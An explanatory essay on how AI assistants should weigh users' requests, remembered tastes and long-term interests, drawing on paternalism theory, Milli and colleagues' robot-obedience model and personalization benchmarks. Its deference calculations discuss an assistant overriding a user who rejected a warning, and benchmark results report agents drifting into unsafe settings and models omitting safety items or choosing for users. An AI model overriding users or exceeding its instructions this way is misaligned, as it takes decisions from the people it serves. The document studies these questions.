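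Most of the memories (84%) were faithful to what users had said, but users can lack control even over accurate memories. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), users wanted to decide what goes into memory. One complained that the system shows which memory it has updated but not which one it has used. A designer can give Ruth this authority with fairly little risk, because notes about her mostly affect her. She should be able to delete even the note about Italian, though the assistant would then have no reason to mention it.

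Authority over a person's good is harder to define. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Jonathan Parry's argument that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. On that view, the assistant could be right that practice would be good for Ruth and still need her permission to act on it.

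### Paternalism about means and ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only in the belief that this will benefit them. Lying can count as interference. It would be paternalistic for the assistant to pretend that it couldn't translate the last page so that Ruth would try it herself. Refusing to translate the page would not be paternalistic if she had asked the assistant last week to refuse.

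A soft paternalist interferes only to make sure someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can explain the danger in his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he clearly knew about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

People also disagree about which mistakes justify interference. Weak paternalists would interfere only with how a person pursues her goals, for example by making her wear a seatbelt if she cares more about safety than convenience. Strong paternalists would also interfere with goals they consider mistaken, such as caring more about feeling the wind in her hair than about the safety of a motorcycle helmet.

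If Ruth believes that reading finished translations will teach her as much as drafting, she is probably wrong about the means to her goal. The assistant can tell her so, which is hardly paternalistic because the choice is still hers. If she would rather see her friends than practise, only a strong paternalist would think she was mistaken.

### "As judged by themselves"

*Nudge* (Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, 2008) defends nudging as a mild form of paternalism and proposes that a nudge should make people better off, "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) compares this to a GPS device, which chooses the route but lets the driver choose the destination.

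The test is easiest to apply when people already know what they want. Sunstein describes Luke, who means to take his heart medication but forgets, and welcomes his doctor's text messages. The test also works for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he could quit and finally does because he can't bear the pictures on the packet. But sometimes the nudge creates the preference. Mary is content with a cheap health plan if it is the default, and would have been equally content with an expensive one if that had been the default. In such cases, Sunstein thinks someone has to look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

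Reminders about an exam that Ruth has entered would be like Luke's messages. Adding grammar notes to every translation by default would be more like Mary's health plan, because Ruth might be happy with whatever she got. Her approval afterwards wouldn't show that the assistant had chosen well. Sunstein nevertheless argues in *Brave New World?* (2025) and *Liberal AI* (2026) that AI-powered "choice engines" could correct people's biases while leaving them free to choose.

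The economist Robert Sugden (2017) objects that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test. He thinks the test applies to few cases if it covers only people who admit to a self-control problem, and is straightforwardly paternalistic if it appeals to what people would prefer without their errors. Sunstein replies that self-control problems are common, citing his online survey of about 200 people, 70% of whom said they had one. He adds that the test was meant to constrain paternalism, and that he and Thaler never denied being paternalists.

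### The hidden rational self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people have underlying error-free preferences. They argue that the idea of such preferences treats a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and assumes a planner could recover the agent's true wishes by removing the shell.

In their example, Joe picks whichever snack the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows what each snack would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it, but those facts may still not determine how much health matters compared with enjoyment. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, and Joe has no truer preference that the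 cafeteria could follow when it arranges the food.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one energy supplier more than another charges for the same product. An assistant could safely correct Ruth if she were about to pay twice for the same stamp.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can tell what Joe prefers without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he would rather have the fruit. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that this gives more weight to how Joe feels in front of the mirror than to how he feels in the cafeteria. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which is the real Joe doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where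 he is.

This objection is awkward for an assistant that trusts what Ruth says when she is planning her year more than what she says at ten at night. But it doesn't show that she is equally well placed to decide at both times. She may overlook urgent letters when she is planning, and she may overlook her cousins when she is in a hurry. The assistant can mention whatever she has left out and let her weigh it, without assuming she has a hidden self. It has much less basis for overriding her because it thinks she really wants something else.

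### When inferring beats obeying

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a mathematical argument for occasional disobedience. A person orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to obey. Every action *a* has a list of features, *φ*(*a*), and its value to the person is the sum of those features weighted by what she cares about, *θ*. She knows these weights but the robot doesn't. She usually orders a good action, but she sometimes slips:

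$$P(\text{order }a)\propto e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(a)/\beta}$$

The larger *β* is, the more random her orders are. An obedient robot follows every order. An inferring robot uses all her orders so far to estimate *θ*, then takes the action that looks best on that estimate. What she gains from the inferring robot is

$$\Delta=E\bigl[\theta\cdot\phi(a_{\text{robot}})-\theta\cdot\phi(a_{\text{order}})\bigr]$$

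Milli and colleagues prove that *Δ* is never negative if the robot has a correct model of the person and uses the average of its beliefs about *θ*. They also prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

Suppose Ruth prefers one of two layouts for her translations, but clicks the wrong one 20% of the time. An assistant that always follows her clicks gives her the better layout 80% of the time. One that infers her preference from her clicks can get it right almost every time after a hundred of them. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from this inference, but the assistant needs longer to learn their preferences because their choices are noisier evidence.

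The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked such features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

For example, suppose Ruth asks for a translation of a letter, and the assistant knows that she values convenience at 2 and practice at 3, so it makes her draft the letter herself. If it doesn't know that catching the morning post is worth another 10 to her, it gives up a translation worth 12 for practice worth 3, leaving her 9 worse off than if it had obeyed.

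Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect gaps in a robot's model of what a person wants. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each, checks whether it would have done the same thing if it had estimated the person's preferences from that order alone. With a complete model it nearly always would, so frequent mismatches suggest that something is missing and that the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features, without making the others worse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience in the meantime.

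The theorem assumes that a fixed *θ* lies behind the orders, which Infante and colleagues doubt in Joe's case. It also counts only the value of the action. If Ruth minds being ignored even when the assistant is right, her dislike is another feature the model may omit.

### The standards of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, because when someone's preferences change or conflict, the preferences themselves can't determine which ones an assistant should serve. The paper proposes that an assistant should instead meet the standards of its role, which society would have to agree on.

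In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone prefers, or that a preference in one context applies in another. If two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is better. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over their immediate requests, and allows for those values to change. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help the person harm them.

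Developers already do something similar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they want for themselves. An assistant would still learn Ruth's preferences, but it would learn from standards for good assistance how to treat them. Companies' published rules for their assistants set some of these standards.

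The same behaviour can be right in one role and wrong in another. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that declines to talk about a user's loneliness and suggests looking for help elsewhere. That could be reasonable for a maths tutor but not for a mental health screener. Similarly, a language tutor might refuse to write Ruth's homework, but a translation service that refused to translate would be useless.

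A general assistant could be either, and Ruth may not have said which she wants tonight. Earp and colleagues also describe the company behind an AI as a third party to the relationship. That company may have reasons to want her to stay dependent on finished translations, so it shouldn't be the only one defining good assistance. The standard that values "can" take priority over requests also doesn't specify when they should.

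### Comply, warn or override

A designer could approach that question with a small calculation, here with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance that Ruth's request conflicts with one of her interests in a way she has overlooked. If the assistant complies and there is a conflict, it costs her 20. A warning costs 1 in time and annoyance, and it prevents the conflict half the time. Overriding her, say by sending exercises and no translation, costs 15 if there was no conflict. It still costs 8 if there was, because the assistant took the decision away from her. The expected costs are

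$$\text{comply}=20p$$

$$\text{warn}=1+10p$$

$$\text{override}=15(1-p)+8p=15-7p$$

Complying is best when *p* is below 10%, warning is best from there to about 82%, and overriding is best above that. At 50%, the expected losses from complying, warning and overriding are 10, 6 and 11.5.

The 8 represents the value of Ruth's autonomy. A mistaken override costs another 7 because she also loses a translation she had good reason to want. If autonomy is worth *A*, overriding costs *A* + 7(1 − *p*), and it is better than warning only if

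$$p>\frac{A+6}{17}$$

| Value placed on autonomy (*A*) | Overriding is best above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 82% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 11 or more | Never |

The moral theories in the encyclopedia entry differ mainly over this number. Many Kantians think that overriding a competent adult's decision for her own good is always wrong, so for them no chance of conflict is high enough to justify it. A consequentialist would weigh autonomy against the other consequences. A contractualist would ask what everyone would agree to if suitably informed. People might well agree to seatbelt laws because they know they neglect the future, but it is hard to imagine them agreeing to let an assistant withhold their letters.

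The calculation also ends with the warning, but Ruth might reply, "I know, just translate it." Suppose *p* was 80%, and that she would always go ahead if there were no conflict. Her reply then lowers *p* to 67%, since she would have changed her mind in half the conflicts. If a second warning would achieve nothing, the expected loss is now 13.3 from complying and 10.3 from overriding. On the original numbers, the assistant should therefore override her even though she has just heard the warning and rejected it. A soft paternalist would not override her, because she now knows what she is doing. The designer can adopt that view by setting *A* above 11 once she has heard the warning, which gives complying the lower expected loss.

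The assistant's estimate of *p* is also only as accurate as its model. If it doesn't know about the morning post, it will overestimate the chance that a translation is bad for her.

### A proposal for each layer

The assistant should normally comply with momentary requests. Few requests have a 10% chance of a serious conflict, and when one does, a sentence of warning is usually enough. If Ruth still wants to go ahead, the assistant should do what she asks unless that would harm someone else. Hard paternalists would reject this, as would consequentialists who put little value on autonomy. Milli and colleagues might accept it for now, but they would expect a better-informed assistant to depart from her orders more often.

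For personal tastes, the assistant should defer even more readily about form and not ask for reasons. It should make an exception for information the user would need. In general, a warning is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{c}{wL}$$

where *c* is the cost of the warning, *w* the chance that it works and *L* the loss from a conflict. In Cahyono's generator example, carbon monoxide could kill the user. If that loss is 10,000, and an extra sentence costs 1 and works half the time, the assistant should include the sentence whenever the risk is above 0.02%. Someone who thinks that a standing instruction binds the assistant exactly as worded would object. But a user who asked for short answers hasn't agreed to go without a warning she doesn't know about, so even a soft paternalist could support the exception.

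For durable interests, the assistant should accept Ruth's considered account of what matters to her, and let her change it. It should be much slower to act on an interest when she isn't currently asking it to. Her resolution about Italian justifies an occasional reminder or an offer to help her draft, but not withholding the translation. A strong paternalist with an objective list of goods would push harder, and might promote Italian even if she had never mentioned it. Infante and colleagues might object that her considered account has no special claim to be the true one.

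Ruth can also ask in advance for more pressure. If she tells the assistant to make her draft every letter until her exam, refusing her tonight takes less away from her, because she chose the arrangement. With *A* at 2, overriding her request becomes the best choice above 47%. She should still be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps with a day's delay if she asked for one.

The same formula produces all these levels of deference, with different numbers for the risk, the warning and the loss, so a single learner could apply it without sorting wants into three layers. It could also estimate some of the numbers from experience. But it couldn't infer *A* from Ruth's requests for translations, because she would make the same requests whether she resented being overridden or only slightly minded. The assistant could ask her how hard she wants it to push, preferably more than once, since her answer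 on New Year's Day may differ from her answer late on a weekday evening.

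## When a request conflicts with a remembered taste

Suppose an assistant has correctly noted that Ruth likes short answers. She pastes in a twelve-page contract for a flat, says she and her mother will go through it clause by clause that evening, and asks, "What should I know about this?" A three-line answer would match the note but hardly help her. Her taste hasn't changed, though, and she will still want a short answer tomorrow when she asks about trains.

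Nothing is wrong with this note, unlike the ones an assistant should never have stored. The assistant only has to decide whether to use it tonight, which means settling three questions in order:

1. Is the taste relevant to the task?
2. Does the request or the situation displace it?
3. If so, should the assistant say that it is setting the taste aside?

A liking for savoury food has nothing to do with a contract, so the assistant could stop at the first question, whether the taste is relevant. A liking for short answers is relevant to almost everything the assistant writes, so it also has to check whether something overrides that taste. Ruth could override it by asking about every clause. Circumstances can also override a taste, for example when a meal is for someone else, money is short or the reader is a judge.

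### The same request in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models notice such facts, using 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same within each pair. In one example, the user likes mouth-numbingly hot food and asks, "What should I order?" at a noodle place. In the first situation, nobody else is eating from the user's bowl. In the second, someone is sharing it and has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Nobody tells the model that the preference no longer fits in the second situation.

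In the selection test, models chose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference, one departed from it and acknowledged doing so, one departed from it silently, and one was off topic. To succeed on a pair, a model had to follow the preference where it fitted and choose either reply that departed from it where it didn't. In the free-generation test, models wrote their own answers, and another model judged whether they used the preference and suited the situation. The table shows five of the eight models.

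| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both of its own answers 72% to 92% of the time.

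One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the reply recommending the house coffee. When it wrote its own answer, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested walking to another shop later. The benchmark counts that answer as a failure, but someone who really drinks nothing else might have welcomed the advice.

The written-answer results are also less certain than the selection results because no person checked the automatic scores. The researchers also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, though some users would find such answers acceptable. But the scorer wasn't just marking every answer as using the preference. When the researchers removed the stored notes in six models, average use of the preference where it didn't fit fell from between 65 and 84 points out of 100 to between 8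 and 16.

Checking only whether a preference is relevant isn't enough. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference for 99.4% of pairs. Another classifier also saw the situation, and judged relevance and applicability separately. It recommended using the preference in 87.9% of the situations where the preference fitted and 25.2% of those where it didn't.

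A stricter instruction, which told models that a preference can be true without applying, had mixed results. In the selection test, Claude Opus 5 misused preferences in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%, but it also used them less often when they applied (67.6%, down from 76.4%). GPT-6 Astra's success rate on written answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, while Kimi K3's fell slightly.

### Deciding first and answering directly

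Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters to find where the judgement goes wrong. Some of their cases came from *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), in which a user who likes jokes and emojis might need a letter asking a court clerk for more time.

Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of unsuitable preferences when asked only which ones suited a task. But when it had to write the letter, it scored 9.44 out of 10 for including those unsuitable preferences, where 10 is the worst.

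When a model applies a remembered preference that doesn't fit the request, it might have failed to recognize the mismatch, decided wrongly, or decided correctly and then not followed its decision. Jang and colleagues found that simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to identify which preferences applied, even when the model's task was to write the answer. They then asked models to state a decision and write an answer in one response. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, models followed a wrong decision more often than they failed to follow a correct one. Having to answer seems to change the decision. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to answer.

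To measure this change, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to its two possible decisions:

$$s=\log p(\text{apply})-\log p(\text{suppress})$$

A positive score means the model leans towards applying the preference. Telling the model that it would also have to answer raised the score for both suitable and unsuitable preferences, but the model still distinguished between them about as well as before. Asking it to end with a fixed sentence instead did not raise the score as much.

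For Ministral on the formal letters, the average rise was about 3. Suppose a joke in the letter to the court scores −2 when the model only has to decide, which means a 12% chance of applying it. Adding 3 brings the score to 1 and the chance to 73%. The first remedy estimates the average rise, *λ*, on separate examples and subtracts it before the model decides:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=s-\lambda$$

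That brings the joke back to −2. In the experiment, the correction raised Ministral's rate of correct rejections on the letters from 15% to 71%. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which a designer may not have.

The other remedy, which needs no such access, uses two requests. The first asks the model to decide which preferences apply, without mentioning writing an answer. The second gives it those decisions and asks for the answer. For Gemma on the formal letters, this cut the score for unsuitable preferences from 9.44 to 1.06, while the score for suitable ones hardly changed (8.23 to 8.22).

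The gains were smaller on cases from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, where the scores for unsuitable preferences stayed between 4.5 and 6.2. The models had also made less accurate decisions on these cases when deciding was their only task, and a separate decision can help only if it is correct. The researchers didn't try either remedy on the larger models in *PairPref*, which show a similar gap between choosing and writing.

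In these results, the models did better when deciding whether a note applied was a separate step from writing. They already had the right notes and could often make that decision, so the results don't favour separate learners for tastes and requests.

### Tastes that change professional settings

The user can see an inappropriate joke in a letter before she sends it, but when an agent uses software for her, a stored taste can change a setting that she never sees. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, built 105 scenarios in which notes about someone's private life were irrelevant to a professional task. In one, an agent has to choose how thoroughly to check data before merging a large product catalogue. Its notes mention that the user skims novels, but that is no reason to choose "quick" checks over "comprehensive" ones.

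For each scenario, the researchers measured the share of important settings that became worse than they were without notes about the user. The share was 5% to 12% across eight models when the notes were neutral, and 38% to 83% when they showed a trait such as impatience or thrift.

The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to cause as much drift as possible, so this worst-case test doesn't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use. Some of the drift came from words, such as "quick", that appeared in both the notes and the settings. After the researchers swapped notes between scenarios so that the words no longer matched, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

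Real tools have settings of this kind. An automatic scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as vulnerable. The researchers ran their procedure on copies of 50 flagged tools and caused drift in 42, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a software project public although it contained code subject to health-privacy law.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral notes. A filter that screened the notes first removed every harmful one, but this was easy because private life and work were entirely separate in these scenarios. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant notes, so strict filtering can make an assistant lose information about what its user likes. One of these cases required the assistant to infer that a follower of the philosopher Peter Singer's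 ethics would probably want vegetarian meals.

### When the assistant forgets or ignores a taste

*Towards Natural Personalization* found that models did worse as histories grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). At 142,000 tokens, they also did worse when most of the unrelated conversation came after the user had revealed the preference. An assistant may therefore be more likely to lose track of a taste that Ruth hasn't mentioned for a while. A one-sentence reminder to review her preferences could help. In the study, such a reminder worked about as well as retrieving similar passages when the model could handle the length of the history, but retrieval worked better for longer histories.

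Retrieval can miss preferences about how the assistant should behave. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents work for four simulated users, modelled on sitcom characters, over 99 sessions covering four months. The users reacted to what an agent did but never named the settings they wanted, such as how much it should explain or when it should ask before acting. The agents then had to choose the right settings.

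| Memory | Correct settings |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search past sessions | 49.9% to 50.0% |
| One file of notes, read in full | 59.2% |

One user had objected to a reminder he hadn't asked for. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only the file showed it to the agent before the agent next had to decide whether to contact him unprompted. The other three retrieved records of what earlier sessions were about instead of how he wanted the agent to behave, so he would have to complain again.

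The file caused the opposite error too. Some preferences differed between work and private life, and agents with the file often applied a preference from one context to the other. They got both contexts right for only 14.4% of these preferences, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory.

An agent that knows a preference may still not follow it. When Li and colleagues told agents the correct setting, the agents almost always selected it. But on the five settings that were hardest for the agents, which included terse replies, their behaviour then matched the setting in only 60% of cases, against 95% for the other 25. Ruth might have to repeat "keep it short" to an assistant that has just read the note.

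Agents that operate phones show a similar weakness. In *iPrefBench* (2026), they scored 77.5% to 91.6% on completing actions but fully succeeded at only 26.2% to 47.7% of tasks, because they often got the user's preferences wrong. When the user's usual choice was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions. They handled preferences worse than average when the instruction or the preference had changed, perhaps because they could still carry on as usual.

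### Tests that reward only following

Yoon and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for assuming that an assistant should always apply a stored preference. More broadly, the survey *Always-On Agents* finds that personalization tests check whether an agent remembers the user and can act on the memory, but not whether it is entitled to act on it.

The criticism is sound, because an assistant that applied every note to everything could get full marks on such a test. Let *A* be the share of suitable preferences that an assistant applies, *M* the share of unsuitable ones that it applies anyway, and *f* the share of all preferences that suit the task. Its error rate is then

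$$E=f(1-A)+(1-f)M$$

The table uses results from *BenchPreS*, which measures both *A* and *M* on formal letters and similar tasks.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Errors if 80% are suitable | Errors if 50% are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 26% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 18% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% | 48% | 44% |

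A test that scored models only on following preferences would rank Gemini first. But if half of the preferences are unsuitable, Gemini makes more errors than Mistral, a much weaker model. The formula also weights all errors equally, although a joke in a letter to a court probably does more harm than a missing bold heading.

An instruction to apply only suitable preferences cut Gemini's misuse from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its use of suitable ones fell by only about 4 percentage points. This worked far better than the stricter instruction did for written answers in *PairPref*. The models differed, but the tasks may also explain the gap in results. Most people know that a letter to a court should be formal, but the *PairPref* models had to infer what one person's hiccups meant for the order.

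Several newer tests address the criticism. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* includes cases where ignoring the preference is correct. *PairPref* is stricter, because a model that always used preferences, or never did, would fail every pair. An agent with no memory would get a perfect score on the tool-drift scenarios, so they don't measure whether an agent uses memory when it should. *Towards Natural Personalization* gives credit for mentioning a preference but not for correctly leaving it out.

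### One contract, both errors

An assistant that applies Ruth's taste for short answers too widely might answer her question about the contract with only the rent, the deposit and the length of the lease. She would then have to ask again when she and her mother reach the clause on repairs. If a missing clause could cost her money, the short answer also works against one of her interests, which is more serious than having to ask twice.

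An assistant that ignores the taste explains every clause of the contract, which is what she needs. The next morning she asks when the train to Turin leaves, and it gives her six paragraphs about routes, fares and luggage. A designer should test both requests together, because the contract alone would favour this assistant and the train question alone would favour the other.

To avoid both errors, the assistant could first decide only whether the note applies, given the request and what Ruth has said about her evening. The note would apply to the train but not to the contract. The assistant would then write each reply accordingly, without changing the note.

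The assistant also has to decide whether to mention that it is setting Ruth's taste aside. *PairPref* accepts departures with or without an acknowledgement, so its results don't show which users would prefer. A comment on the length would be pointless if Ruth had asked about every clause, but the assistant has inferred what she needs from a remark about her mother, and it could be wrong. It could begin, "I've covered every clause, since you're going through it tonight," and she could then ask for a summary.

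The assistant has more reason to mention a conflict with a remembered taste when the result would otherwise be hidden. If Ruth usually wants the cheapest option and the assistant chooses a more expensive storage plan because her work files need backups, it should tell her before she gets the bill.

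## When a request or a taste works against an interest

Ruth wanted every clause of the contract explained that evening, so her taste and her needs only seemed to conflict. Sometimes a request or a taste does work against her interests. She may want another finished translation although she is trying to learn Italian, or a three-line answer that has no room for a safety warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their assistants should behave, and both companies use these documents in training.

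### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things for Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to consider when someone gives it a task. The table applies them to Ruth's letter accepting the flat in Turin.

| What Claude should consider | Anthropic's example | Ruth's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone asking for "a word that means happy" may want several | A finished translation |
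| Final goals | Someone with one bug to fix wants all the code to work, so Claude should mention other bugs | Getting the flat |
| Background desiderata (unstated standards) | Keeping to the same programming language | A polite letter with little commentary |
| Autonomy | Voicing concerns about how the user wants a bug fixed, then trying to fix it that way | Her right to decide who writes the letter |
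| Wellbeing | Noticing the stress of a user who expects to lose their job | Her hopes for her Italian |

These don't match the three layers. Tastes belong among the background desiderata, but so do standards that almost any user would expect. A final goal is the reason for the request, and learning Italian isn't the reason for this one. Ruth's durable interest falls mainly under wellbeing, which Askell and colleagues describe as the user's long-term flourishing.

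The constitution is more specific about reliance. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, might not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Ruth has said so, so the assistant shouldn't assume she would endorse a year of finished translations. The constitution doesn't specify what Claude should do instead, and nothing in the passage requires it to refuse.

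Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and colleagues worry that a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations, could teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person. A rule that language learners must always attempt their own draft before Claude helps would have a similar problem, because it would apply even when a learner has to send a letter by a deadline. Askell and colleagues accept that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate than rules.

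### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI made a small revision to it on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and a much larger one on 29 October. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address.

The first principle of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to customize the tool, as far as was safe and feasible. The new version has five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant could respect Ruth's autonomy by translating every letter she pasted in. The newer value gives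 it a reason to offer her language practice too, although a very literal reading would also favour lessons for people who only want the code.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes the passage closest to Ruth's case. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how users might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or had time to think. They might regret sending an angry email, or see that the harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". GPT can raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

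The revision also covers memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that GPT should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so, and should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. So if the assistant had only guessed from Ruth's questions that she wanted to learn Italian, that guess could not override her instruction to "translate this letter".

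OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that GPT's tone and style can adapt to what a user implies, but defaults such as truthfulness change only if the user explicitly asks. A taste for short answers can affect both kinds of default. Dropping pleasantries changes only the assistant's style, but dropping a warning about carbon monoxide may give the user a false idea of what is safe, and a general liking for brevity doesn't seem enough to justify that.

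### Where the weighing stays open

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree about Ruth's letter. Both want the assistant to look beyond her literal words, voice a concern if it has one and leave the decision to her. Both also reject engagement as a goal. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and OpenAI has committed not to optimize for time on its site that doesn't benefit users.

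OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's overall judgement about a user's needs. Anthropic's exception for people who want to improve their abilities fits Ruth more directly than anything in the OpenAI passage. OpenAI's rules about inferred preferences are more useful when the assistant isn't sure she has that goal.

Both documents use the word "appropriate" where a designer would need a weight. Claude should give "appropriate weight" to long-term flourishing, and GPT can raise considerations for reflection "when appropriate". A designer can't determine from either phrase how often to mention Ruth's Italian, or how much inconvenience a reminder may cause. In the deference calculation, the answer depended on numbers somebody had to choose. OpenAI argued in March that a model can't determine which trade-offs to make through intelligence alone, so better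 models won't remove the need for that choice.

Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since few people would mind a pause before sending one. KIberblick describes another easy one, in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. Ruth's translations are harder because no single one does her much harm.

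Published rules also describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text.

### How a liking for short answers affects what people are told

KIberblick reports another principle from the October revision, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. Cahyono's November 2026 benchmark, RememberedAs, comes close to testing this directly, because it compares answers with and without notes beyond the basic facts about the user.

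Each of the 100 decisions has two or three optional items and two or three critical ones, which could change what the user does or protect them from harm. The question never mentions the risk. One AI model wrote 400 candidate scenarios, another checked them, and a fixed rule selected 100, which Cahyono read. Two other models graded the answers. An omission counted only if both agreed that a critical item was absent, and it counted as silent only if neither found any sign in the answer that something was missing.

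In 20 of the scenarios, such as deciding whether to buy term or whole life insurance, the right choice depends on the user's own priorities. For these, the graders also noted whether the answer recommended an option without explaining the trade-off.

| Model | Missing a critical item, facts only | Missing a critical item, with "Prefers short, simple answers" | Chose for the user, with the same note |
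|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Without the note, the models chose for the user in at most 3% of cases. With it, Gemini told a user travelling to Edinburgh with two young children simply to take the train, because it was better for their carbon footprint and usually easier. The user had expressed a taste about the length of answers, but the model also decided how much cost, time and carbon should matter to the family.

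Most of the omissions occurred because the answers were shorter. Gemini's median answer fell from 482 words to 38. Across all five models, answers written with a note about brevity or anxiety missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers without one, but only 3 points more often when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. The models did protect critical information to some extent. With such notes, Gemini kept 70% of critical items, down from 88%, and 23% of optional items, down from 45%. Serving the purpose of the taste would have meant cutting nearly all the optional items before any critical ones.

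A momentary request can have the same effect. When the user added "Please keep it simple" to the question and the model had no note about brevity, GPT-6 Luna missed a critical item in 26% of answers, more than twice as often as with the stored taste. Gemini did so in 51%. A request made in the moment is a stronger reason to simplify than an old note, but the person making it is no more likely to know about the missing warning.

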